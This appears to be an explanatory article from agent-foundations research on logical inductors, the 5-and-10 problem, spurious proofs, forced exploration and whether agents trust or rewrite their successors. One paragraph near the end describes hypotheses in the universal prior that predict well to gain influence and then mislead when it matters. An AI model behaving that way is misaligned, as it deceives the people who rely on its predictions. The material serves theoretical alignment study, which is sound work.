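# Exploration, spurious counterfactuals and self-trust in decision makers built on logical induction

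## What is a logical inductor, and what does it mean for an agent to trust its successor?

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016), and they call any algorithm that meets their standard a logical inductor. Such an algorithm assigns probabilities to arithmetical conjectures, to the possible outputs of long computations, and to claims about its own probabilities. This makes it a natural basis for a mathematical model of an agent that reasons about itself, including its future actions.

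An agent built on logical induction can keep false beliefs about actions it never takes. The usual remedy, called exploration, is to force it to try every action now and then. But forced trials can make the agent do worse, so an agent that can rewrite itself or build a replacement might prefer to leave them out. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision makers, disagree about whether it would. The dispute draws on the theory of logical induction and on older work about when an agent can trust its successors.

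### Uncertainty about mathematics

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove, from logical uncertainty, which more thinking can resolve. Their example is a computer whose program is public but whose output nobody has seen. An onlooker may be empirically uncertain about the output because the input came from an unseen coin toss. An onlooker who also knows the input may still be logically uncertain, because the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and the onlooker has never worked that out.

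Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit in question is a 7. In formal logic, every statement implies any true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum, even if they have not finished the long calculation needed to find the digit.

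An agent is a program, so what it will do tomorrow is a mathematical fact about that program. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a Bayesian agent with access to its source code should already be certain of its own action, because probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. No real program can do this in general, since it would have to finish computing its decision before it began to decide. Instead, it has to assign probabilities to sentences such as "this program outputs *left* on day 40".

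Beliefs about mathematics do not settle if we start with a probability distribution over mathematical sentences and update it on each theorem as it is proved. Demski and Garrabrant trace the problem to a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem: no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable starting distribution therefore does not contain even one correct hypothesis, and the beliefs swing about as theorems come in.

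### Prices and traders

Logical induction requires only that probabilities be hard to bet against, which is weaker than requiring full consistency at every moment. Each sentence has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the algorithm posts a price for every share, and that price is its probability for the sentence, so 70 cents means 70%. A slow theorem prover, called the deductive process, runs alongside this market and publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n the list might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

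A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at today's prices, based on the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that the time needed to compute its orders for day n is bounded by a polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot jump from buying to selling at an exact threshold.

While most sentences remain undecided, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

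The same paper illustrates the criterion with an example. Suppose the algorithm prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By then the trader has spent 5 dollars, which is the most it could have lost. From then on, each share is worth a dollar but still costs 50 cents, so the trader is 50 dollars ahead by day 100 and 500 dollars ahead by day 1,000. This market is not a logical inductor. To become one, it must raise the price quickly enough that the daily gaps between the price and a dollar add up to a finite total. Otherwise the trader could still earn without limit by buying a share every day.

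A logical inductor can learn to price provable sentences correctly before their proofs are found, if the sentences follow a pattern. Take a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, where no general proof of this exists and the only way to confirm any single case is to run the program. The sentences "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down. A trader could profit by buying each one whenever its price was low and waiting for the proof. So a logical inductor must come to price the nth sentence near a dollar by day n, however much later the confirmation arrives. The theorem covers every efficiently generated sequence of provable sentences, which can include sentences about an agent's own code.

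Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors exist, by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates all efficient traders at once, gives each a budget and a small weight, and adds up their orders. It then uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the combined orders can earn at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. For example, consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Buying is profitable if the price is below 80 cents, and selling is profitable otherwise. Because traders can't jump from buying to selling as the price changes, their combined orders balance at some price in between. For later and later sentences of this form, the price converges to 80 cents. Paradoxes like this are hard to avoid when a program's behaviour depends on its own probabilities,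 as an agent's does. A logical inductor also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current prices, with an error that shrinks towards zero.

### Expectations and self-trust

An agent needs estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of sentences. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably defines exactly one number, whether or not anyone has computed it. For example, one such variable equals 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false (assuming the axioms prove or disprove the conjecture). For a variable X between 0 and 1, the inductor's expectation on day n is the average of its prices for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n", and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". If the four prices on day 4 were 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expectation would be 0.6. These expectations converge as n grows, and in the limit, as with ordinary expectations, the expectation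 of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

Two theorems relate the inductor's present beliefs to its later ones. Eₙ denotes its expectation on day n, and m is a later day.

The first theorem is that Eₙ(X) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(X)). The present estimate of X is approximately equal to the present estimate of what the later estimate will be. If an inductor expected its estimate to rise, it would have raised it already, much as a share price already reflects news that everybody expects.

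A reasoner can satisfy this equation without trusting its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes a reasoner that gives some sentence a probability of 50%. The reasoner is certain that by a later day it will have computed the answer, but will believe the opposite of the truth. Its expected later probability is still 50%, so the equation holds.

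The second theorem excludes such cases. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be above p, then its present probability on that supposition is at least about p. In this sense it defers to its later self. The theorem can't use the exact condition "above p", because of sentences like "my probability for this sentence on day m will be below p". If the inductor supposes that its probability on day m will be above p, it can conclude that this sentence is false, so it would be wrong to defer to the high probability. The theorem therefore uses a graded condition, whose value rises from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of probabilities. The inductor then defers to its later self's approximate probability, but can still disagree with the exact one on paradoxical sentences.

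All of these guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one could set every price on day 23 to zero and the market would still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether the criterion is met. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. If a computable rule gave, for each provable sentence, a day after which its price stayed near 1, one could test any sentence by searching for a proof while also looking for a low price after that day. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the procedure would decide which sentences are provable, which no algorithm can do. An agent that relies on these theorems may therefore make any finite number of decisions using worthless estimates. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

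### An agent built on an inductor

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not act on them. To build an agent from one, let U be the agent's utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things go by the agent's own standards. If the agent and its surroundings are both computations, U is a logically uncertain variable, meaning that their code together determines its value but the agent has not had time to compute it. The agent's code also determines what it does, so the inductor has prices for "the agent takes action a" as well.

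The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. If "the agent goes left" costs 20 cents and "the agent goes left and U exceeds one half" costs 15, then the probability that U exceeds one half, given that the agent goes left, is 75%. Averaging such probabilities over the whole range of U, as in the definition above, gives the conditional expectation of utility given an action. The agent computes this expectation for each available action and takes the action with the highest. Philosophers call this general approach evidential decision theory, because it ranks actions by the utility that taking them would indicate.

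What an action indicates can differ from what it causes. Suppose a clerk has not missed a day's work in thirty years. If his colleagues learned that he had stayed at home on Tuesday, they would conclude that he was seriously ill. They would be using a conditional, which means inferring what else is probably true from a piece of news. But if he had simply decided to stay at home that day, he would have had a pleasant day in the garden. That is a counterfactual, and it is what the clerk needs when he considers taking the day off. If he used the conditional instead, he would go to work to avoid being ill, even though staying at home would not make him ill.

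The agent described here evaluates its actions using only conditional expectations. Demski and Garrabrant note that these can be undefined, because an agent certain that it will not take an action gives that action probability zero, and the conditional expectation becomes zero divided by zero. Even when the conditional expectation is defined, the definition doesn't guarantee that it matches what the action would have caused.

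### Successors and tiling

A successor is whatever later makes decisions in the agent's place. It may be a new machine that the agent builds, or the agent itself after being rewritten or learning for another year. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between these cases, because when an agent is part of its own world, its future self is another object in that world that its present actions affect.

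A property that persists from an agent to its successors is usually said to tile. The term comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which modelled agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve further ones in turn. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a definition that suits many kinds of agent. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify it, the first would not prefer to. A set of properties tiles if, at every stage, an agent with those properties trusts the later stages in this sense. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, because an agent might reject one kind of change to its successor but want to make another. Under this definition, forced exploration tiles if an agent that explores would not prefer to remove exploration from its successors.

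Reflective consistency applies the same demand to a whole decision rule, which should not recommend replacing itself when the choice is between decision rules. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably, including Demski (2024) in *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with proving tiling theorems. Demski and colleagues cite causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their causal effects, as a rule that fails to meet this demand in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second, smaller prize. Once the box is closed, causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the agent can no longer change the contents. Before the prediction, though, the theory recommends replacing itself with a rule that takes only the closed box.

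An agent usually cannot foresee everything its successor will do. Trust would be easy if it could, but a successor that did only what its maker had already worked out would be of little use. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with planning a drive to a strange city, where you choose the route beforehand and leave the individual footsteps to your later self. So the agent has to base its trust on what it knows in general about how the successor reasons.

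### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The first attempts at a theory of such trust used agents that reason by proof, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stood in their way. It states that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", the system also proves P. Writing □P for "P is provable", this is □(□P → P) → □P. Even a sound system therefore cannot express general confidence in its own methods by proving "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, because it can prove this only for sentences that it also proves.

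Suppose an agent performs an action only after proving it safe, and is considering a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The agent does not know which action the successor will choose, but it knows that the successor will do x only if the axioms prove "x is safe". To approve the successor, the agent must prove, for every x the successor might do, that if the axioms prove "x is safe", then x is safe. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove this implication for a given x also prove that x is safe. The agent could therefore approve the successor only if its axioms already proved every possible action safe, including disastrous ones. A system that proved the same kind of implication for every sentence would prove every sentence, including contradictions. The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms if its own stronger axioms prove them reliable, but each generation then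 has weaker axioms than the one before.

This is the Löbian obstacle. Assuming that the successor is trustworthy does not remove it. Demski and Garrabrant report that agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to put off a task forever, always confident that they will do it later.

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not prove that any such agent tiles. The deference theorem for logical inductors shows a possible substitute for the principle "if I prove it, it is true", which leads to contradiction. The inductor instead has "if I will later find it very likely, it is very likely". This avoids contradiction because the inductor is never completely confident and knows its later prices only approximately. An earlier device, the reflective oracle, had already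 let probabilistic agents reason about themselves, but Demski objects that it does so by letting a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. An agent that can do that can easily trust its later self. A logical inductor cannot look ahead in this way, so its trust needs a different basis.

In the discussion below his call, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and need "much less suspicious-looking solutions". There is a good case for using logical induction as a basis for tiling, and a limited tiling theorem already exists for agents built on it. But the two self-trust theorems are about beliefs, while an agent leaves decisions to its successor. Those decisions depend on conditional expectations, including those for actions that the agent and its successor might never take.

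## Why can a good reasoner hold false beliefs about actions it never takes?

Suppose an agent that wants only money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this choice, known as the 5-and-10 problem, because an agent that reasons about its own code can end up taking the five, and further thinking does not correct the mistake. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes the faulty reasoning informally. The agent supposes that it takes the five, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, and concludes that five dollars is more than ten.

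### A valid proof that the ten is worth nothing

In Demski and Garrabrant's formal version, the agent and its world are two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is x, and if the agent takes 10, the payoff is y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take 10.

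Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0". The search finds a proof of P, for the following reason:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take 10, and in formal logic an if-then statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then".
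4. So if P has a proof, P is true. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so the axioms can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove P itself. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and P is true. But the second half of P is true only because the agent does not take 10, and the agent does not take 10 because it has proved P. As a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the agent had taken 10, the second half is false, because an agent that takes 10 gets ten dollars.

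Löb's theorem in its usual form sets no limit on the length of a proof, but the agent has to stop searching at some point. A bounded version of the theorem covers this case. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, each tries to prove that the other will cooperate, which is true only if the other's search succeeds. For every sufficiently large k, both searches succeed and both copies cooperate. The self-fulfilling proof leads to a good outcome in that game, but in the 5-and-10 problem it makes an agent that searches for long enough take 5, while an agent with a very short search takes 10 by default.

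Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs could mislead agents of this kind. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, then built a concrete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent acts on any valid proof supplied by a separate program, which searches only for a proof in favour of the worse action.

Both examples are rigged, and Demski and Garrabrant admit this of theirs, in which the agent looks only for reasons to take 5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest. In the simple problem it would take 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But Slepnev shows that this order of search is not safe in general. If the world runs a long computation before it pays out the ten dollars, a genuine proof has to follow that computation and so gets longer. The spurious proof stays about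 the same length, because it can ignore a part of the program that the agent never reaches, so the agent may find it first. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0, taking the five would be the right choice, but the agent might make it because of a spurious proof, so the choice would not be evidence of good reasoning.

### The same failure in a betting market

An agent built on a logical inductor does not wait for proofs, so this argument does not apply to it directly. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a version of the problem in which such an agent also fails. Each day the agent takes either 5, which yields a utility of 0.5, or 10, which yields 1. It takes 5 if its expected utility conditional on taking 5 is higher than its expected utility conditional on taking 10, and otherwise it takes 10. With some logical inductors, this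 agent ends up taking 5 forever.

In Garrabrant's example, one trader starts with most of the wealth. The standard algorithm, from Garrabrant and colleagues, allows this. It uses a list of all efficient traders and gives each entry half the weight of the one before. The order is arbitrary, and the list may contain repeats. A designer who put the same trader in the first ten places would give it 99.9% of the starting wealth, and the result would still be a logical inductor.

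The wealthy trader makes conditional bets, which it can put together from ordinary shares. Let a TEN share pay a dollar if the agent takes 10 today. Let a HIGH share pay a dollar if the agent takes 10 today and its utility is above one half. Suppose that TEN costs one cent and HIGH costs a hundredth of a cent. Then the probability of a utility above one half, given that the agent takes 10, is 1%. It ought to be 100%, because taking 10 always yields a utility of 1. A day in this market goes as follows:

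1. The trader sells 100 HIGH shares for one cent in total and buys one TEN share for one cent, so the bet costs it nothing.
2. It makes similar bets for other levels of utility, which hold the conditional expectation for 10 near 0. It also bets, correctly, that taking 5 yields 0.5. No other trader has enough money to move these prices much.
3. The agent compares a number near 0 with a number near 0.5 and takes 5.
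4. The deductive process publishes the agent's action. TEN and HIGH are now both worthless, so the trader owes nothing on the shares it sold and gets nothing for the one it bought.
5. The trader starts the next day with the same wealth and makes the same bets.

If the agent had taken 10, the trader would have owed 100 dollars on its HIGH shares and received one dollar on its TEN share. But the bet keeps the agent from taking 10. A trader who bet that 10 was the better action would have been right but still earned nothing, because a conditional bet lapses for both sides when its condition is false.

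Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process outputs each day's action and utility before the next round. If it takes longer, the trader can do the same thing on a sparser sequence of days.

### Why the market does not correct the price

This market appears to fail the logical induction criterion. HIGH and TEN pay out in the same circumstances, so a trader could buy HIGH for a hundredth of a cent, sell TEN for a cent and keep the difference. If prices stayed at these levels, the trader could repeat this every day and exploit the market.

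But these prices fall over time. Since the agent always takes 5, a trader could also profit by selling TEN every day. The price of TEN must therefore fall fast enough that its sum over all days is finite, or the trader's gains would be unlimited. The price of HIGH can stay at a hundredth of the price of TEN as both fall, which keeps the conditional probability at 1%. For example, suppose TEN costs 1/n² dollars on day n. A trader that buys one HIGH share and sells one TEN share every day will then earn less than $1.65 in total.

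The trader could try to make up for the shrinking margin by trading more and more shares. This is risky if the deductive process has not yet published the link between that day's action and its utility, because it is still possible, given what has been published, that the agent takes 10 and gets nothing. The trader would then lose about a dollar on each pair of shares. The trader's budget therefore limits how many pairs it can trade. So the better the inductor predicts that the agent will take 5, the less anyone can earn by correcting its beliefs about 10.

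The theorems about logical inductors are compatible with this outcome. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices come to respect the relations between weighted sums of sentences, provided that the weights stay bounded. The difference between the prices of HIGH and TEN must therefore tend to zero, but their ratio need not tend to 1, because dividing by the price of TEN amounts to using a weight that grows without limit.

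*Logical Induction* also proves that the probabilities conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for the original axioms with that sentence added. But the theorem guarantees nothing about probabilities conditional on a false sentence. If the added sentence says that the agent takes 10 on a day when it takes 5, the enlarged set of axioms is contradictory. The deductive process eventually rules out every assignment of true and false, and from then on no trader's holdings have any value to count, so any prices satisfy the criterion.

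### Why a small probability is not enough

Giving every action some positive probability keeps the conditional expectations defined, but it does not make them accurate.

In a reply to Garrabrant's post, William_S suggested adding traders at each decision with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum, hoping that the wealthy trader would then lose its money. Sam Eisenstat answered that it would not, because the trader's bets lapse whenever the agent does not take the action, whatever probability the market gave it. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the action. A fixed minimum would also conflict with the logical induction criterion. If the market always gave 1% to an action that never happened, a trader could sell one share a day and gain a dollar every hundred days.

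Small probabilities also magnify errors, because a conditional expectation has the action's probability as its denominator. The numerator is the expected utility counting only the cases in which the agent takes that action. Suppose the agent takes 10 with probability 0.001, and taking 10 yields a utility of 1. The numerator should then be 0.001 and the conditional expectation 1. If the numerator is too low by 0.0006, the conditional expectation is 0.0004 divided by 0.001, or 0.4. This is less than the 0.5 for taking 5, so the agent takes 5. If the agent took 10 half the time, the same error would give 0.4994 divided by 0.5, or 0.9988, and the agent would still value 10 above 5. A logical inductor's errors shrink towards zero, but they need not shrink faster than the probability of an action that the agent has stopped taking.

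Errors can also make conditional probabilities too high. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. Their definition therefore caps conditional probabilities at 100%. It also sets them to 100% when the price of ψ is zero, which is convenient in proofs but would make any action priced at exactly zero look perfect to an agent choosing between actions. The false belief in Garrabrant's example therefore requires the price of TEN to be tiny but positive.

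Even accurate probabilities can mislead an agent if its uncertainty comes from the wrong source. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the best action may look worse than the inferior one. The agent's probabilities are accurate, but it has made the same mistake as the clerk who goes to work to avoid being ill. Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty about the situation often leaves spurious proofs intact. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still go through the same spurious reasoning on the assumption that it does.

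### Is the wealthy trader a fair example?

Slepnev replied to Garrabrant that some idealised agents avoid this failure without a rule that forces them to try actions. These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a program ever stops, and therefore whether a sentence has a proof. Soares and Fallenstein describe one such agent, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and checks whether the axioms prove that some available choice leads to each one. It makes the first choice for which such a proof exists. In the 5-and-10 problem, it starts with the ten-dollar outcome, finds that taking 10 provably leads to it, and takes 10.

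A spurious proof cannot mislead this agent. It looks only for proofs that a choice leads to a given outcome, starting with the best outcome, so it does not reject 10 because of a proof that taking 10 yields nothing. It also cannot act on a statement that is true only because its condition is false, since whenever it acts on a proof that a choice leads to some outcome, it makes that choice and the condition is true. Slepnev concluded that the problem lies in the approximation, not in the ideal being approximated. But the ideal has its own limits. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this agent can find the best choice only if there is a proof that this choice leads to a good outcome, and there may be none in an environment with chance events.

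Eisenstat agreed that ideas from the proof-based setting also solve Garrabrant's example. He suggested making the inductor's prices obey the rules of propositional logic and giving probability 1 to every sentence that already has a proof. Since the utility is the action divided by 10, the sentence "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1" is easy to prove. HIGH and TEN must then have the same price, and no amount of wealth can make their prices differ. The ratio of the two prices is therefore 1, however small they are, and the agent takes 10.

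This repair works because the agent can prove in time what each action leads to. Eisenstat regards the 5-and-10 problem as only an illustration. In the decision problems that motivate this research, the agent lacks the computing power for such proofs and has to generalise from experience. Suppose that taking 10 started a computation that set the payoff but was too long for the agent to run before deciding. No proof would then link HIGH to TEN in time, and an agent that never took 10 would have no past cases to learn from. Eisenstat expects such problems to require new ideas.

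William_S also asked whether a trader with most of the wealth represents the fundamental difficulty. Eisenstat answered that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, though he calls this a difficult question. He expects this partly because he worries about the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that weighs all computable hypotheses. Some of these hypotheses might predict well only to gain influence, then mislead the predictor when it matters. The wealthy trader resembles them because its bets are accurate whenever the agent's action tests them.

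Garrabrant's construction proves that meeting the logical induction criterion is not enough to make an agent choose sensibly. It is weak evidence about how often such agents would fail, because it shows only that a bad logical inductor exists, and a designer has to choose the wealthy trader by hand. An inductor with an ordinary list of traders might well price HIGH correctly in such a simple problem.

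A low estimate can also go uncorrected without the wealthy trader. Early prices are unreliable, so taking 10 may look worse than taking 5 on some early day. If the agent then stops taking 10, traders that value it correctly no longer earn anything from their bets. If the payoff also can't be proved in time, the estimate may stay low. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general pattern: a low estimate leads the agent to avoid an action, which removes the feedback that would have corrected the estimate. The wealthy trader makes this failure certain, whereas without it the outcome depends on the early prices and on which traders happen to be rich.

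In the same way, an agent that never rewrites its own code could form false beliefs about doing so. The purpose of exploration is to provide the missing feedback, which the agent can get only by taking the action.

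## How does forced exploration correct these beliefs, and how much is needed?

To stop the agent from taking 5 forever, Garrabrant adds two rules to its code. He fixes a small number ε, say 0.01. Each day the agent works through four rules in order and follows the first one that applies:

1. If the price of "the agent takes 5" is below ε, it takes 5.
2. If the price of "the agent takes 10" is below ε, it takes 10.
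3. If its expected utility conditional on taking 5 is higher than its expected utility conditional on taking 10, it takes 5.
4. Otherwise it takes 10.

Rules 3 and 4 describe the original agent. Rules 1 and 2 make it take any action it is nearly certain it will not take. This is a form of ε-exploration, in which an agent tries each action with a small fixed probability ε at every decision, however bad the action looks.

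### Why the agent comes to take 10

Suppose the wealthy trader holds the conditional expectation for 10 near 0, so that rule 3 favours 5. If the agent took 5 every day, the price of TEN would fall towards zero. But once the price is below ε, rule 2 makes the agent take 10, and anyone who bought TEN for less than a cent receives a dollar. Traders could therefore profit by buying TEN if its price stayed below ε, or by selling it if the price stayed well above ε, since the agent would then take 5 every day and TEN would never pay out. So the price converges to ε, and the agent takes 10 on about one day in a hundred.

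Those days ruin the wealthy trader. At the prices in the earlier example, it loses 99 dollars each time the agent takes 10, or about a dollar a day on average. The trader could try to prevent the exploration by buying enough TEN to keep the price just above ε, but then it would lose a cent per share every day and eventually run out of money, however much it started with.

Exploration also limits how much a rare action can magnify small errors. The action's probability now stays near ε or above, so errors grow at most about a hundredfold, and those that shrink to zero still do so after being magnified. The conditional expectations therefore converge to 0.5 for taking 5 and 1 for taking 10. Once they are close to these values, the agent takes 10 unless rule 1 applies, and by the same betting argument the price of "the agent takes 5" converges to ε.

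Garrabrant concludes that the agent takes 10 on all but a fraction ε of days. Strictly, the share of days on which it takes 5 need not converge. That share must repeatedly return to about ε or lower, but in between the agent may take the same action many times in a row.

The agent on each day is a separate program with more computing time than the one before, so its evidence comes from trials by simpler versions of itself. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* (2018), a forum post mostly critical of forced trials, points out that evidence from simpler versions helps even an agent that faces a choice only once. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one of size 10^999 in the same situation and see what happens when the smaller agent explores.

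### Trials that the inductor cannot foresee

Garrabrant's rules get their randomness from the agent's own prices rather than from a coin toss. The talk *What would I do?* (Garrabrant, 2020) illustrates the method with a simpler program, which predicts its own choice and does the opposite. It goes left if its price for "I go left" is below one half, and otherwise goes right. If the price stayed away from one half, a trader could profit by betting on the choice, so the inductor can do no better than treat the program as a fair coin. Replacing one half with another number gives a biased coin.

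Later versions of the agent keep this coin separate from the actions. For each day n there is an exploration sentence Sₙ, which is true exactly when its own price on day n is below ε:

Sₙ ↔ Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε

Sₙ resembles the earlier sentence about a price of 80 cents, and its price converges to ε for the same reason. The agent explores on the days when Sₙ is true, and then takes whichever action it least expects to take while exploring. With k actions, it takes each at least ε/k of the time in the long run. Once the market has set the price of Sₙ, the agent can check it to find out whether to explore. But the market has to set all of that day's prices before the answer can be checked, and no other polynomial-time program could predict the answer much better.

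Exploring on a fixed schedule would not work, though it would be simpler. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) explains that if the inductor can predict when the agent will explore, it can predict which action the agent will take, and its conditional expectations for the other actions may again be undefined or poor. Suppose the agent took 10 on every hundredth day and otherwise followed its expectations. The wealthy trader could stay out of the market on those days and make its usual bets on the other 99, knowing they would lapse. The agent would gain plenty of experience of taking 10, but the trader would lose no money from it.

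Unpredictable trials also have a drawback, because they show what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, which can differ from what happens when others can predict the action.

### From the chicken rule to random trials

The idea of acting against one's own predictions is older than logical induction. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, described a proof-based version, which he credited to Vladimir Nesov and himself. His agent, meant to make updateless decision theory (UDT) precise, uses a halting oracle to find out which proofs exist. If the axioms prove that the agent will not take some action, it takes that action at once. This is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. If there is no such proof, the agent looks for a provable utility for each action and takes the action with the highest one.

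Slepnev worked through Newcomb's problem, but the argument also applies to the 5-and-10 problem. It is easy to prove from the world's code that if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 10. Suppose the axioms also proved the spurious sentence that if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0. They would then prove that the agent does not take 10. The chicken rule would make the agent take 10, so the axioms would have proved something false. Sound axioms prove only truths, so they cannot prove the spurious sentence.

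An agent with sound axioms therefore never carries out the threat. The threat is enough to ensure that the axioms do not rule out any action, so the agent can add "the agent takes 10" to them and work out what follows without contradiction. In Nesov's words, the rule yields "consistent theories of consequences for all possible actions". The agent cannot prove that it will never carry out the threat, because by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own axioms consistent. *Musings on Exploration* calls this implicit exploration. The agent takes the unchosen action only in certain models (hypothetical worlds that satisfy the axioms), where there is a "proof" that it will not take that action.

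Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, found that a class of proof-based agents needs something like this rule. His agent has a list of possible utilities for each action and records the first one that the axioms prove would follow. If the axioms proved that the agent would not take an action, every utility would provably follow from taking it, and the agent would record the first utility on that action's list. Benson-Tilsen showed that the lists guarantee the best choice, whatever the payoffs are, only if every list starts with the highest possible utility. A proof that the agent will not take an action then makes that action look as good as possible. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe, which works from the best outcome down, has the same protection. Benson-Tilsen still found the strategy unappealing, since the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own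 self-knowledge".

*Troll Bridge*, a post about a decision problem that turns such rules against the agent, connects the chicken rule to random exploration in four steps:

| The agent takes an action if | What this protects | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| it has proved that it will not take it | a consistent theory in which it takes the action | never, if the axioms are sound |
| the action has probability zero | a conditional expectation that is not zero divided by zero | never, if the axioms are sound and only disproved sentences get probability zero |
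| the action has a probability below ε | regular experience of the action | about a fraction ε of the time |
| an outside source of randomness selects it, with probability ε | regular experience of the action | about a fraction ε of the time |

The proof version and the probability-zero version are equivalent if the agent gives probability zero to exactly the sentences it can disprove. But Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for logical probabilities, the probability-zero version may give an action only an infinitesimal probability. Raising the threshold to ε also covers very unlikely actions, which matters because estimates conditional on them are nearly as bad as undefined ones. The two versions with ε differ only in where the randomness comes from.

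The important change is from probability zero to ε, because the agent then takes actions it had only threatened to take. A proof-based agent derives the consequences of an action from code, so a consistent theory is enough. An agent that generalises from experience needs cases in which it took the action, because bets about an action lapse when the agent doesn't take it. After Garrabrant's talk, Ben Pace suggested that the agent merely pretends it will sometimes take the odd action. Garrabrant replied, "It will in fact do them with probability ε." He agreed that the rule is "awful", but called it the best available remedy for spurious counterfactuals.

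People do not seem to need forced exploration. They can remember that ten dollars is more than five without occasionally taking the five-dollar bill. A commenter on the talk attributes the difference to how much each reasoner assumes. People assume the world runs on simple rules and extrapolate to things they have never tried. An agent that assumes only that the world is computable can't rule out that diving into a sewer brings a reward, and it will never find out unless it dives. On this view, the agent needs forced trials because it assumes very little, and an agent with well-founded assumptions about its world could manage with fewer.

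### Two ways to use the results

Once the agent explores, it has to decide which experience to count. Two standard rules answer this differently. Both explore whenever Sₙ is true. On other days, they choose as follows:

- LIEDT (evidential decision theory with a logical inductor) takes the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | the agent takes a).
- LICDT (causal decision theory with a logical inductor) takes the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | the agent takes a, and Sₙ is true).

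Here Uₙ is the utility on day n. Garrabrant's agent is a version of LIEDT. LICDT estimates what follows from an action using only the times the agent takes it while exploring, so it treats exploration as a randomised trial. Suppose the clerk who never misses work sometimes stayed at home because of a coin flip. If he judged by those days alone, as LICDT does, he would learn that a day at home is pleasant. LIEDT would count every day at home, including those when he was ill.

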